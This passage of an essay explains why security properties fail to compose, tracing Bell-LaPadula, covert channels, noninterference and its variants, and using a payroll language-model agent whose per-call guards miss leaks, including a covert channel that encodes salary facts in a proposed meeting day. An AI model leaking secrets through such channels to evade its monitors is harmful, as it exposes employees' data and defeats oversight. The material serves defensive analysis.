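# Why security and confidentiality properties fail to compose across sequences of actions

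## States, actions, runs and observers

In computer security, composition means building a larger behaviour from parts, either by running steps one after another or by connecting components so that the output of one feeds another. A security property composes if the whole is guaranteed to have it whenever every part does. Many properties do not compose, and confidentiality properties are well-known examples. A system can pass a security check at every step and still reveal a secret by the time it stops.

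The problem matters in practice for language-model agents. In these programs, a language model repeatedly chooses an operation, calls a tool (an ordinary software function) to carry it out and receives the result, until the task is finished. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant safeguard on these agents as a guard that inspects each tool call in isolation and decides whether to permit it. Operators then treat the whole sequence as approved because each call was.

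Suppose an agent in a company's payroll office has tools for reading files, writing files and sending email. At the end of each month, a clerk asks it to prepare the payroll summary and contact the company's outside accountant. The agent reads the payroll file, which lists every employee's salary, writes a summary to a shared folder, and emails the accountant. A guard checks each action separately and approves all three, because the agent has permission to read payroll and write to that folder, and it sends email to outside firms every day. The company also has a rule that no individual's pay may reach an outsider, but the three approvals don't show whether the agent followed it. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes this pattern, where text from a call such as read_file becomes an argument of send_email, as both essential to complex tasks and a constant risk of exposing private data.

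### The model

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that can affect what it does next. For the payroll agent, this includes the files, the table of permissions, the mailbox and the text in the language model's context. An action is one step that may change the state. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes an action by two functions. step(s, a) is the next state when action a occurs in state s, and output(s, a) is the result the action returns. Reading the payroll file changes the state even though the disk stays the same, because the salaries are now in the model's context and can affect everything the agent writes afterwards.

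A trace, or run, is the sequence of states or events in one execution. The payroll agent's run looks like this:

s0 → (read payroll file) → s1 → (write summary) → s2 → (send email) → s3

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as a sequence of states. Work on agents tends to record events instead. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) builds the trace from user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and leaves out the model's internal reasoning. Either choice works for the payroll agent, which does one thing at a time. When several agents work in parallel, there may be no single order of events, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) records only which events came before others and may have influenced them.

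In this theory, a system is the set of all traces that something can produce. The payroll agent's set contains this month's run and the runs that would have taken place if the file had held other salaries or the language model had randomly chosen different words. Runs that never happen are included because an outsider who knows how the agent works can reason about them, and part of what the outsider learns comes from that reasoning.

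High means secret information or the people cleared to see it, and low means public information or the people who can see only that. The payroll file is high. The clerk's request is low because it is the same every month and the accountant knows of it, and the email is low because it leaves the company. *Flowsh* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in agents, writes the two levels as L and H, with L below H. Two levels are enough for the payroll agent, but *Flowsh* also describes a finer scheme in which each document carries a list of authorized readers, and only readers on both lists may see text drawn from two documents.

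The low observer here is the accountant, who receives the emails and sees nothing else. The model must specify what each observer sees. The security researchers van der Meyden and Zhang do this with a function that gives what each party observes in each state. If the accountant can also see when an email arrived, the function should include the arrival time. A proof that omits arrival times gives no assurance about leaks through timing.

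Information can reach the accountant without any salary appearing in an email. Rushby says that information flows from one party to another exactly when the first party's actions change what the second perceives. If the accountant would see the same thing whatever the payroll file contained, the agent satisfies noninterference, meaning that what the low observer sees does not depend on high inputs. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes the same idea from the observer's side, requiring that low users cannot rule out any possible behaviour of the high user from what they observe.

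This requires more than keeping the accountant out of the payroll file. *Expressing Information Flow Properties* (Kozyri, Chong and Myers, 2022) points out that neither access control nor encryption can directly restrict everything that a program derives from a secret. The accountant has no permission to open the file but can still learn its contents if the agent passes them on in some other form.

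### Three kinds of guard

Guards on such an agent differ in how much of its behaviour they have to go on.

A per-action check allows or blocks an action based on that action and the current state, with no memory of earlier actions. Kekatos and colleagues list typical rules, such as refusing payments above some amount, restricting the agent to approved tools, and asking the user before any deletion. In the payroll office, such a check can stop the agent from opening an off-limits file or writing to a forbidden address. It can also search an outgoing email for the word "salary". It has much more trouble determining where text came from. A figure of 412,300 in the email looks the same whether the agent took it from the payroll file or from the company's published accounts. Palumbo and colleagues make this point about the send_email call, which may be safe when its body depends only on a public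 document and unsafe when it depends on sensitive material.

A per-action check has no memory of its own, but it can take earlier steps into account if the state records them. Suppose that the reading tool sets a marker, "payroll file opened", which stays in the state. A check that consults this marker can block the email two steps later. This works only for steps that somebody thought to record, and the part of the state that a check consults often holds no trace of the step that mattered.

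A single-run monitor can use the full history of the current run but has no access to other runs. Clarkson and Schneider give a rule that such a monitor can enforce, which forbids the system from writing to the network after reading from a file. This rule blocks the payroll agent's email whatever the summary looks like, but it also blocks an email telling the accountant that the summary will be late. A finer rule would block only emails whose content depends on the payroll file, and the monitor of Palumbo and colleagues records such dependencies for this purpose. However, it is difficult to determine when text from a language model depends on something in its context. The cautious approach is to assume that it always does, but this still blocks the email about the delay.

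The history available to a single-run monitor also depends on where a run ends. If the agent writes the summary on Monday and a new run attaches it to an email on Tuesday, a monitor that resets with each run has no record on Tuesday of where the summary came from. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) finds this reset in the widely used agent safeguards and proposes a safety record that persists across runs. This in effect treats Monday and Tuesday as one longer run, so the monitor has a longer record of what happened but still doesn't compare it with what would have happened on other data.

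Some leaks can be detected only by comparing runs. Suppose the summary stays in the shared folder and the email contains no figures, only a proposal to talk on Tuesday or Thursday. The agent proposes Thursday whenever the payroll file lists redundancy payments, and Tuesday otherwise. Someone may have planted an instruction to do this, or the model may have picked up the habit by itself. An accountant who knows the habit can tell from the proposed day whether the file lists redundancy payments. In a single run, though, the email looks like an ordinary meeting proposal. A single-run monitor could stop the leak by blocking every email sent after the agent reads the payroll file, but this would block harmless emails too.

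Now compare this agent with another one that tosses a fair coin to choose the day, whatever the file contains.

| Payroll file | Day proposed by the leaking agent | Day proposed by the coin-tossing agent |
|---|---|---|
| lists redundancies | Thursday | Tuesday or Thursday |
| lists none | Tuesday | Tuesday or Thursday |

The coin-tossing agent has four possible runs, and the accountant learns nothing from any of them, because each day is equally likely with each kind of file. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) gives an example of a secure system with the same structure, in which two secret events and two public ones occur in all four combinations. The leaking agent has only two of the coin-tossing agent's four runs. It leaks because the other two are missing, but this can't be seen from a single run. For example, either agent could have produced a run in which the file lists redundancies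 and the email proposes Thursday.

Kozyri and colleagues give an example in which Alice joins a group called "Broccoli Fans" on a social network, and her coworkers start to see advertisements for broccoli. They might have seen the same advertisements anyway, so showing that her membership made the difference requires a second run in which Alice does not join and the advertisements do not appear.

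A check can compare runs deliberately. For example, the company could run the payroll agent twice on the same request, once with the real file and once with a copy from which a clerk has removed the redundancy payments, and see whether the proposed day changes. Comparing runs also applies to properties other than secrecy. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2023) includes robustness, the guarantee that a disturbance will not push a system far off its expected course, among the requirements that involve comparing several executions.

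Comparing runs detects only differences that appear in the runs somebody tried. If the agent behaves partly at random, one pair of runs may differ by luck, as the coin-tossing agent's would half the time, and Pandey and colleagues accept that the evidence for such agents can only be statistical. The company also has to decide which differences matter. If the accountant is entitled to know the total wage bill, an email that changes with the total is not a leak, and the comparison should use only files with the same total. Deliberate, permitted release of some secret information is called declassification, and the check depends on how accurately the company describes what it has chosen to release.

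### Four failures under one phrase

The phrase "does not compose" covers at least four different things. Wu and colleagues use it for guards whose safety record starts afresh with every run, while Pandey and colleagues include leaks that show only between runs. Older work on confidentiality often means the connection of whole components. With the payroll agent, the four look like this:

- Forgotten history: the guard passes an email containing the summary because it has no record that the agent took the figures from the payroll file.
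- A violation visible only between runs: the agent proposes Thursday if the file lists redundancies and Tuesday if it does not, and either email is harmless by itself.
- Permitted releases that add up: the company lets the agent tell the accountant the total wage bill every month, and when one employee leaves and nothing else changes, subtracting one total from the other gives that employee's salary.
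- Components that leak when connected: the payroll agent and a mail agent each publish only whether they have handled an odd or even number of confidential messages, which random dummy messages make uninformative, but once they send the dummies to each other, these count equally on both sides and a mismatch reveals that a confidential message came in from elsewhere.

These failures have different causes. With forgotten history, the run contains the evidence, but the guard did not keep it. The remedy is to store that history, either in a monitor or in a label that travels with the data. This failure can also occur when no secret is involved. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that manages a 5G network and gradually moves capacity away from the public-safety service. Each change passes its local check, but the service eventually misses its required recovery time.

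Even a perfect memory of one run isn't enough to tell whether the choice between Tuesday and Thursday depends on the secret payroll data. The company can compare runs, accept false alarms, or keep the payroll file away from whatever part of the agent writes the email, so that the choice of day can't depend on it.

The problem with the monthly totals lies in the policy, since every guard enforced it correctly. Even a check that compares runs would pass both emails, because the company allowed them to depend on the totals. A limit on the combined releases would help, but setting it requires working out what an outsider could compute from them.

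Better records inside each of the two connected agents would not remove the leak. Each agent was secure on its own because its dummy messages could vary independently of anything else the accountant could see, and connecting the agents removed that independence. The designer has to restrict how the agents connect, or require a stronger property of each one first.

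## 1973–1992: from checking each access to comparing whole runs

Until the early 1970s, government offices protected classified data by keeping different classifications on different computers, a policy later replaced by the aim of letting people with different clearances share one machine (Hook, 2008, *Lecture 4*). In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) looked for a proof that such a machine would never give anyone unauthorized access to information.

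### The Bell–LaPadula model

The model has subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, such as files. Every subject and object has a security level, made up of a classification such as Secret and a set of categories such as "nuclear" or "Europe". One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A subject also has a current level, which may be lower than its clearance, so that a person cleared for Secret material can do less sensitive work.

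Two mandatory rules restrict access:

- No reading up: a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's.
- No writing down: a subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's current level.

The first rule is the simple security property, and the second is the *-property, or star property. A third rule requires every access to appear in a table of permissions.

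The 1973 report contains only the first of the two mandatory rules. Near its end, Bell and LaPadula describe a program that has permission to add text to a file. If the program adds material more secret than the file's label allows, people without clearance for that material can read it. Later reports added the second rule to prevent this. The rule applies even when the user is trustworthy, because the user's program may contain hidden instructions to copy what it reads.

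In the payroll office, an agent with the payroll file open must be running at the high level, so the second rule stops it from emailing the accountant, whatever the email contains.

A state is secure if every access open in it obeys the rules, and a system is secure if it can reach only secure states. According to the first form of Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem, a system is secure if it starts in a secure state, no action changes a security level, and every access that an action opens obeys the rules.

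The proof is by induction over steps. Suppose the state before an action is secure. Every access open after the action was either already open or opened by that action. The old accesses still obey the rules because no level has changed, and the new ones obey them by the second condition. The new state is therefore secure, and the same argument covers every later action. In a later version of the theorem, actions can change levels, as long as each action also closes any access that the new levels would forbid.

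The same reasoning works for any state invariant, meaning a property that one can test on a single state and that no action makes false. If an invariant holds at the start, it holds after every sequence of actions. A per-action check can enforce an invariant by computing the next state and refusing any action that would break it. For example, the payroll office could limit the agent's total payments this way, provided that the state includes a running total.

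The theorem doesn't show that the chosen invariant protects anything. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory reversed the second rule so that subjects could write to objects below their own level. A program could then copy secret text into an unclassified file, yet the same theorem holds for the reversed model, with essentially the same proof. McLean concluded that the theorem is a fact about induction over states and has no special connection with security. He acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had only wanted to show that their property was inductive.

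### System Z and changing labels

Readers could object that nobody would adopt the reversed model's rule. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, therefore described System Z, which obeys the original rules but protects nothing. It starts in a secure state and has one type of action. When any subject asks for access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants access.

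UC Davis' *Lecture 6* (2026), from Matt Bishop's computer security course, works through a single request, in which a low subject asks to read a high object. System Z relabels the object as low and lets the subject read it. In the new state, a low subject is reading a low object, which obeys both rules. Every later state also obeys them, so System Z counts as secure, although anyone can read everything after the first request.

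The rules allow this because they compare levels only within one state, so no rule relates an object's current level to its level in the previous state. This gap already existed in 1973, when Bell and LaPadula proved a revised theorem under which clearances may rise and classifications may fall during operation.

McLean argued that a definition of security needs conditions on actions as well as on states. In the version that Bishop teaches, a new access must also obey the rules under the previous state's security levels. The low subject's request then fails, because the object was still high when the request arrived. A designer can pass this test by splitting the action in two. The first action lowers the object's level without granting any access, and the second grants the low subject access to the object, which was already low in the previous state. Both actions pass, and together they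 do what System Z did in one step. McLean's own conditions have the same weakness, and McLean admitted that lowering an object's level while nobody is using it can lead to breaches.

The usual reply to System Z is that labels must not change, a principle called tranquility. Strong tranquility forbids any change of level while the system runs, which rules out System Z. Weak tranquility permits some changes, but the sources disagree about which ones. University of Texas' *Lecture 10* defines it as allowing changes that respect the "spirit" of the policy. UC Davis defines it as allowing any change that doesn't violate the two mandatory rules, and by that definition System Z is weakly tranquil. McLean objected that the published model didn't include tranquility and that one of its example rules violated it. McLean also thought a system that never relabelled anything would be too confining to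 be practical.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, rejected the criticism. The model, Bell replied, had always covered only selected aspects of security, and designers who wanted to exclude System Z could add tranquility, which Bell traced to the 1973 report. Bell also gave a case in which a mass downgrade is right. Forward observers carry a device that must destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to capture it. The device overwrites every file and then marks the empty files as unclassified.

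Bell's case shows that a blanket ban on relabelling would be a mistake. It also shows a limit of testing states. The downgrade is safe only if the device overwrote the secret files before relabelling them. As Bell notes, the model doesn't represent the overwriting, so its states are the same whether or not it happened.

The rule against writing down has a similar gap. Hook quotes a 1976 wording of it that applies when a subject has one object open for reading and another open for writing at the same time. A program can instead read a high file, close it, lower its own current level and then write to a low file, and every state along the way obeys the rules. McLean, crediting Debbie Cooper with the point, observed that the rule is too weak for a program with memory, which can take the secret down to the lower level, and too strict for one without memory, which could safely write to a low file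 as soon as it had closed the high one.

The language model's context gives the payroll agent this kind of memory. McLean suggested that the rule should forbid a program from writing to a lower level than one it has already read from. To enforce that version, a guard needs a record of what the program has read.

### Covert channels

Even with fixed labels and a record of every read, information can move in ways the access rules don't cover. A covert channel passes information through a shared resource that nobody intended for communication. In an example from UC Davis' *Lecture 21* (2026), two programs, p and q, have no permission to communicate but share a file system. To send a bit, p creates a file named 0 or 1, then a second file named "send". Once q has checked whether 0 or 1 exists, it can delete "send" to signal that it is ready for the next bit. The files can be empty because their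 names carry the secret.

This is a storage channel, because it uses an attribute of the shared resource. A timing channel uses the timing or order of events, as when one program slows another by using more of the processor. How serious either kind is depends partly on its capacity. UC Davis' *Lecture 22* (2026) rates one bit per hour as probably harmless in most circumstances and a million bits per second as probably dangerous. The payroll agent's choice between Tuesday and Thursday has a capacity of only one bit a month, but the accountant can learn from that bit whether the company is making redundancies.

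The permissions table can also be a channel. Rushby points out that the Bell–LaPadula model doesn't treat this table as an object, and that two of the model's example rules are known to leak. Suppose a high program can reclassify a shared file from low to high, and a low program then asks to read the file. The low program can infer from the system's answer whether the high program reclassified the file, so the answer reveals one bit even though it is correct.

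McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) explains that whether the rules cover such channels depends on the analyst, because the model doesn't define what counts as reading or writing. If an analyst counts listing file names as reading, the rules forbid the channel between p and q; otherwise, they permit it. Developers who used the model therefore had to search for covert channels separately.

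### Noninterference

In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference. A system satisfies noninterference if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the high user's commands and running the rest from the same initial state gives the low user the same outputs as the full sequence. This formal definition doesn't mention files or access.

Rushby writes this with a function called purge. Let α be a sequence of actions, do(α) the state that the system reaches by performing α from its initial state, and dom(a) the user who performs action a. Then purge(α, u) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a user who must not affect u. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

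output(do(α), a) = output(do(purge(α, dom(a))), a)

The left side is the result a user gets from action a after the real sequence. The right side is the result the same user would have got if everyone who must not affect them had done nothing. The definition therefore compares the real run with a second run that may never have taken place. Later work proved that no requirement on single runs is equivalent to this definition.

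UC Davis' *Lecture 12* (2026) illustrates the definition with a machine whose state is two bits, a high bit H that starts at 0 and a low bit L that starts at 1. Heidi, the high user, and Lucy, the low user, each have two commands. The command xor0 leaves a bit as it is, and xor1 flips it. Heidi enters xor0, Lucy enters xor1, and then Heidi enters xor1.

In the leaking version, every command acts on both bits, and Lucy sees L after each command. In the safe version, each user's commands act only on that user's bit, and Lucy sees L only after her own commands.

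| Command | Leaking machine (H, L) | Lucy sees | Safe machine (H, L) | Lucy sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0, 1 | – | 0, 1 | – |
| Heidi: xor0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | – |
| Lucy: xor1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Heidi: xor1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | – |

Applying the definition means deleting Heidi's two commands. Only Lucy's xor1 remains, and on either machine it changes L from 1 to 0, so Lucy sees 0. On the leaking machine she saw 101 when Heidi was active, so Heidi interferes with Lucy. If Lucy knows that L started at 1, she can also work out what Heidi typed. Heidi's first command left L at 1, so it must have been xor0, and her second flipped L, so it must have been xor1.

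On the safe machine, Lucy sees 0 with or without Heidi's commands. Heidi's commands don't change what Lucy sees in any other sequence either, because they can't affect L or add to Lucy's output.

Both changes to the machine are necessary. If Heidi's commands acted only on H but Lucy still saw L after every command, Lucy would see 100 when Heidi was active and 0 when Heidi was not. The extra digits would reveal how many commands Heidi had entered, though not which ones. UC Davis works through a longer example of this kind, in which the low user sees seven digits where the purged run gives five. It counts this difference as a violation of noninterference.

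The definition also rules out the earlier failures. In System Z, a high user can write a secret into a file and a low user can then read it. Removing the high user's command changes the low user's output, because the secret is no longer in the file. The channel between p and q also violates the definition, because the names that q finds depend on what p did.

McLean's 1990 paper lists assumptions behind this result. One is that high information enters the system only as high input. A program that turns a low user's random seed into a secret encryption key breaks this assumption. The program could show the key to every low user and still pass, because there are no high commands to delete. McLean proposed treating the key-generating program itself as a high input.

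The payroll file raises the same difficulty if it is already on the disk when the run begins, because purging removes only commands and nobody entered the salaries as a command during the run. One solution is to model loading the file as a high action. Another is to use nonleakage, a related property that Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues discuss alongside noninterference in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*. Nonleakage compares the same actions from two different starting states. If those states look the same to the low user, the resulting states must too. For the payroll agent, this means giving it the same request with two different payroll files, as in the Tuesday and Thursday comparison.

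### The unwinding theorem

Noninterference is a statement about all sequences of actions, and even the two-bit machine has infinitely many, so nobody can test them one by one. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer published the unwinding theorem, which replaces this task with checking conditions on single actions.

In Rushby's version, the developer first defines what it means for two states to look the same to a user u, written s ~u t. This must be an equivalence relation, so if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. For Lucy, two states of the machine look the same if they have the same L. The theorem then has three conditions:

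1. Output consistency: if two states look the same to the user who performs an action, the action returns the same output in both. In symbols, with u = dom(a), s ~u t implies output(s, a) = output(t, a).
2. Step consistency: if two states look the same to u, they still look the same to u after the same action in each. In symbols, s ~u t implies step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).
3. Local respect: an action by someone who must not affect u leaves the state looking the same to u. In symbols, s ~u step(s, a) for every such action.

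If all three conditions hold for every user, action and state, the system satisfies noninterference.

The proof is again by induction, but it now compares two runs, one performing the full sequence and the other the purged sequence. The claim is that if the two runs start in states that look the same to u, they end in states that look the same to u. This is obvious when the sequence is empty. The remaining case is a sequence that begins with some action a.

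If the user who performs action a may affect u, purging keeps a and both runs perform it. By step consistency, the two new states look the same to u. If that user must not affect u, purging deletes a and only the first run performs it. By local respect, a does not change how the first run's state looks to u, so it still looks the same as the second run's state. In both cases, the two states look the same to u and the remaining sequence is shorter, so the induction hypothesis applies. At the end, output consistency guarantees that u gets the same output from both runs.

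The safe version of Heidi and Lucy's machine meets the conditions. Heidi's commands never change L, so local respect holds. If two states have the same L, they still have the same L after the same command runs in both, so step consistency holds. Lucy's output depends only on L. The leaking version fails local respect because Heidi's xor1 flips L.

Checks on single actions can therefore guarantee noninterference over every sequence, as long as the system is deterministic. For a system with forty commands, a developer has to prove the conditions for each command, and the guarantee then covers any program built from them, however long it runs.

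Rushby also proved a converse, that every secure system has some definition of "looks the same" that satisfies all three conditions, so in principle the method can apply to any secure system. In the proof, two states look the same to u if no future sequence of actions could lead to different outputs for u. In practice the developer needs a definition that is easier to work with, and Nelson and colleagues note that such definitions can be hard to write and audit.

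### Why a guard cannot test the conditions during a run

The theorem is about single actions, but a per-action check cannot necessarily apply it while the system runs. The conditions require different information to test. Local respect compares the state before an action with the state after it. A guard with access to the whole state could make this comparison as each action happens, and could block Heidi's command if it were about to change L.

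Step consistency compares two states from which the same action could start, only one of which is the system's actual state. Suppose the machine gives Lucy a new command, copy, which sets L to the value of H. Local respect doesn't apply, because Lucy is allowed to affect what she herself sees. If H is 0 and L is 1 when Lucy enters copy, L becomes 0.

A harmless command that always sets L to 0 would have made exactly the same change. To tell the two commands apart, one has to ask what would have happened if H had been 1. The harmless command would still have set L to 0, but copy would have left it at 1. Nothing in the actual run answers this question, so someone has to settle it by examining the command itself. (Output consistency compares two states as well, and the same problem arises there.)

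This is why developers prove the conditions of a system in advance. For copy, the proof fails as soon as they read the command's definition. For the payroll agent, the corresponding step is the language model writing the email. Two states that differ only in the payroll file look the same to the accountant, so to establish step consistency, the company would have to prove that the model writes the same email whatever the payroll file contains. The proof is much easier if the company keeps the payroll file, and anything derived from it, away from the part of the agent that writes the email.

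### What this means for access rules

Rushby used the unwinding theorem to show that the rules against reading up and writing down do guarantee noninterference if the levels are fixed and the access control mechanism meets three assumptions. First, an action's output depends only on objects that its user may read. Second, the new value of any object the action changes also depends only on those objects. Third, an action changes only objects that its user may write to.

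These assumptions give "read" and "write" definite meanings, and an analyst can no longer ignore file names. Fixed levels rule out System Z. The second assumption again compares two states, so it is a claim about how the system works, and no log of past accesses can confirm it. A guard can check the access rules one request at a time, but their safety depends on facts that someone has to prove beforehand.

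Where permissions change during a run, Rushby recommends directly checking each action that changes them against the unwinding theorem. UC Davis describes another approach, in which the policy uses the history of the run to determine which commands are deleted. If a user enters a command before anyone has given them the right to use it, the command must not affect what others see. The same command may do so if entered after another user passes them the right.

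### Verified systems and permitted flows

Nelson and colleagues surveyed operating-system kernels, storage systems and other programs with computer-checked proofs of noninterference or a related property. The developers of NiStar, a kernel that uses labels to track the secrecy of files and programs, proved noninterference using unwinding conditions. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved nonleakage. The seL4 policy lets the scheduler, which decides when each program runs, affect every program, but no program may affect the scheduler. Otherwise one program could signal to another by changing the schedule.

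These proofs don't all guarantee the same thing. Some systems, including one version of the CertiKOS kernel, have proofs of output and step consistency but not of local respect. One process may then be able to tell that another has acted, even if it can't read the other's data. In some proofs, a single "action" can contain an unlimited number of system calls, so the developers still had to reason about long sequences inside one step. All the surveyed systems run a single thread, and Nelson and colleagues describe the extension to concurrent systems as challenging.

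Many systems also have to let some secret information out. Rushby's example is a controller that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption device, but the address bypasses the device so that the network can read it. The controller's output depends on its input, so the controller violates ordinary noninterference. The actual policy is that information may pass from the input side to the network only through the encryption device or the bypass.

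Ordinary purging deletes all of the input side's actions, which is too much. Haigh and Young, whose definition Rushby adopted, keep an input action if the encryption device or the bypass later acts and could have passed on its effects. Whether an action counts as a violation therefore depends on the actions that follow it. Even so, Rushby proved an unwinding theorem for policies of this kind, so conditions on single actions are enough. Nelson and colleagues give a form in which step consistency is weaker, applying only when the two states look the same to both the observer and the user who performs the action. The encryption device may pass on what it knows, but no action by the input side may directly change what an observer on the network sees.

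The theorem doesn't restrict what the encryption device releases. A faulty device that forwarded messages unencrypted would satisfy the policy, because the information would still take the permitted route. Rushby treats whether the device works correctly as a separate problem.

All of these results assume a deterministic system, in which the same commands from the same state always produce the same outputs. The coin-tossing payroll agent is not deterministic, so its full run and its purged run can differ by chance. To cover such systems, researchers in the later 1980s compared sets of possible outputs instead of two individual outputs.

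## 1986–1990: two secure components that leak when connected

The 1982 definition of noninterference makes sense only if each sequence of commands leads to exactly one output. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon give a one-line program that breaks this assumption by setting a public variable to either 42 or 7, without specifying which. The program handles no secret, but it fails the test because two runs from the same starting state can end with different values. According to the notes, whatever determines the choice might depend on a secret, so the failure may be a real leak.

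Real systems are nondeterministic for ordinary reasons. According to UC Davis, the definition assumes that a system handles one input at a time and that each output follows directly from an input, but real systems have many asynchronous events. If two messages can reach a program in either order, the same commands can produce different outputs from one run to the next.

The later definitions ask instead what the low observer can rule out.

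### Nondeducibility

Ian Sutherland published the first such definition in 1986. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* explains it in terms of possible worlds, where each possible world is one complete run of the system. Let W be the set of all runs, l(w) what the low observer sees in run w, and h(w) the high inputs in that run. Information flows from high to low if some observation rules out some sequence of high inputs that the system otherwise allows. A system satisfies nondeducibility if this never happens:

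for all w1 and w2 in W, there is a w in W with l(w) = l(w1) and h(w) = h(w2)

This means that anything the low observer can see is compatible with any possible high input. Guttman and Rowe's *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (2015) phrases this as "Everything possible is compossible", using Leibniz's word for things that are possible together. If the payroll file counts as a high input, the coin-tossing agent satisfies the definition. The leaking agent doesn't, because an accountant who sees Thursday can rule out a file without redundancies.

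Purdue's example of how nondeducibility differs from noninterference is an encryption device. One high user enters a message, another supplies a random string of bits, and the device sends the low user a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Deleting the message changes the output, so the device violates noninterference. It still satisfies nondeducibility, because for every message there is some random string that would have produced the same output. Nondeducibility seems the better criterion here, since the random string hides the message.

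However, the device still satisfies nondeducibility if the "random" string consists of zeros 99% of the time, even though the low user can then read the message with few errors. Nondeducibility and the other definitions in this section are possibilistic, meaning that they depend only on which runs can happen, not on how likely each one is.

A proof from Purdue University concludes that nondeducibility and noninterference are equivalent for deterministic systems with one high and one low user. UC Davis's treatment of the two-bit machine seems to conflict with this. The machine's low user sees seven digits where the purged run gives five. UC Davis counts the machine as nondeducible because the extra digits don't reveal which commands the high user entered. But they do reveal that the high user entered something, so the machine fails by the formula above. Whether it is nondeducible depends on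 whether the secret is only which commands the high user entered or also whether the high user entered any.

In 1990 McLean raised another objection. Exchanging l and h leaves the formula unchanged, so the definition can't distinguish a flow from high to low from a harmless flow from low to high. In McLean's example, a low user enters a number, the system shows it to a high user, and the high user must then enter a different number. A low user who entered 7 knows that the high user did not enter 7, so the system fails the definition even though the only real flow is from low to high. Nondeducibility can avoid this only by excluding systems that ever refuse an input.

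Nondeducibility also fails to protect information about when confidential messages arrive. Suppose the payroll agent answers enquiries with "busy" or "clear". It may say "busy" at any time, but it says "clear" only if no confidential message has arrived yet. An accountant who hears "clear" learns that nothing confidential came in before the enquiry. Yet the answer rules out no sequence of confidential messages, since any sequence could have arrived afterwards, so the agent satisfies nondeducibility. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2008) use the same fact in a proof about asynchronous systems in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*. If a low observation is compatible with no high activity, it is compatible with any high activity, because the high user can always act after the observation ends.

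### Generalized noninterference

Daryl McCullough of Odyssey Research Associates proposed a definition, now called generalized noninterference (GNI), that takes account of when high inputs arrive. A system satisfies GNI if, for any run it allows and any insertion or deletion of high inputs anywhere in that run, it also allows a run with the altered high inputs and the same low inputs and outputs. The high outputs may differ.

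*Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* gives a formula. Let Σ be the set of traces, σ|L the low inputs and outputs in trace σ, and σ|HI its high inputs. Then GNI requires

∀σ1, σ2 ∈ Σ ∃σ ∈ Σ (σ|L = σ1|L ∧ σ|HI = σ2|HI)

This looks like the formula for nondeducibility, but each trace here records what every user enters and receives at each time step, even when that is nothing. So σ must have the same high inputs as σ2 at the same times, whereas Sutherland's definition requires only that the high inputs fit somewhere among the low events. The agent that says "clear" therefore fails GNI, because inserting a confidential message before the enquiry makes that answer impossible.

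The same paper has a small example of a system that passes. It has four traces, one for each combination of a high bit and a low bit, and in each trace both users repeat their own bit at every step. The low output copies the low input. The high output is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they agree.

| High input | Low input | High output | Low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
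| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the high input forces a change in the high output, but never in what the low user sees. GNI allows this because no low user sees the high output. When the system is part of a larger one, however, its high output may be another component's high input.

GNI allows some leaks even in a single system. Like the 1982 definition, it protects only high inputs. In 1990 Wittbold and Johnson pointed out that a high user can also choose inputs according to a strategy. Suppose the encryption device generates the random string itself and shows each bit to the sender before the sender enters a bit of the message. The sender can then choose message bits that produce any desired output. The device still satisfies GNI, because every output is compatible with every message given a suitable random string. Wittbold and Johnson proposed that the low user should be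 unable to rule out any high strategy, a property called nondeducibility on strategies.

### Connecting the components

Developers usually verify only the parts of a system that matter for security, so they need to know what happens when those parts work together. Guttman and Rowe credit McCullough with first raising this question for information flow. McCullough's own explanation appears in a US Air Force report, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), and begins with a counterexample to nondeducibility.

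This is the leak between the payroll agent and the mail agent described earlier, except that each system reports whether its count of high messages is odd or even only after a low signal, "stop". System A can send this signal to system B at any time.

McCullough used a different pair of components, here called Front and Back, to show that GNI also fails to compose. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes them in detail.

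- Front receives high messages and sends one high response to each. If a low user enters "cancel", Front eventually sends out a "cancel" of its own. If it has answered every high message by that moment, it may also tell the low user "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to.
- Back also answers each high message, but it doesn't send out a "cancel". It may report "nothing to cancel" if it had answered every high message when "cancel" arrived.

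Each component satisfies GNI. If we insert a high message before the cancellation in a run where Front reports "nothing to cancel", Front can answer the extra message in time, so the report is still legal. If we delete a high message instead, Front omits the response. A run without a report needs no adjustment because the report is optional. These adjustments change only high outputs, which GNI permits, and the same reasoning works for Back.

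When Front and Back are connected in a loop, each sends its responses to the other as high messages. Front's "cancel" also goes to Back. The low user sees the reports from both.

1. A high user sends Front a message.
2. Front answers it. The answer goes to Back, which now has an unanswered message.
3. Back answers that message. The answer goes to Front, which now has an unanswered message.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the components keep running.
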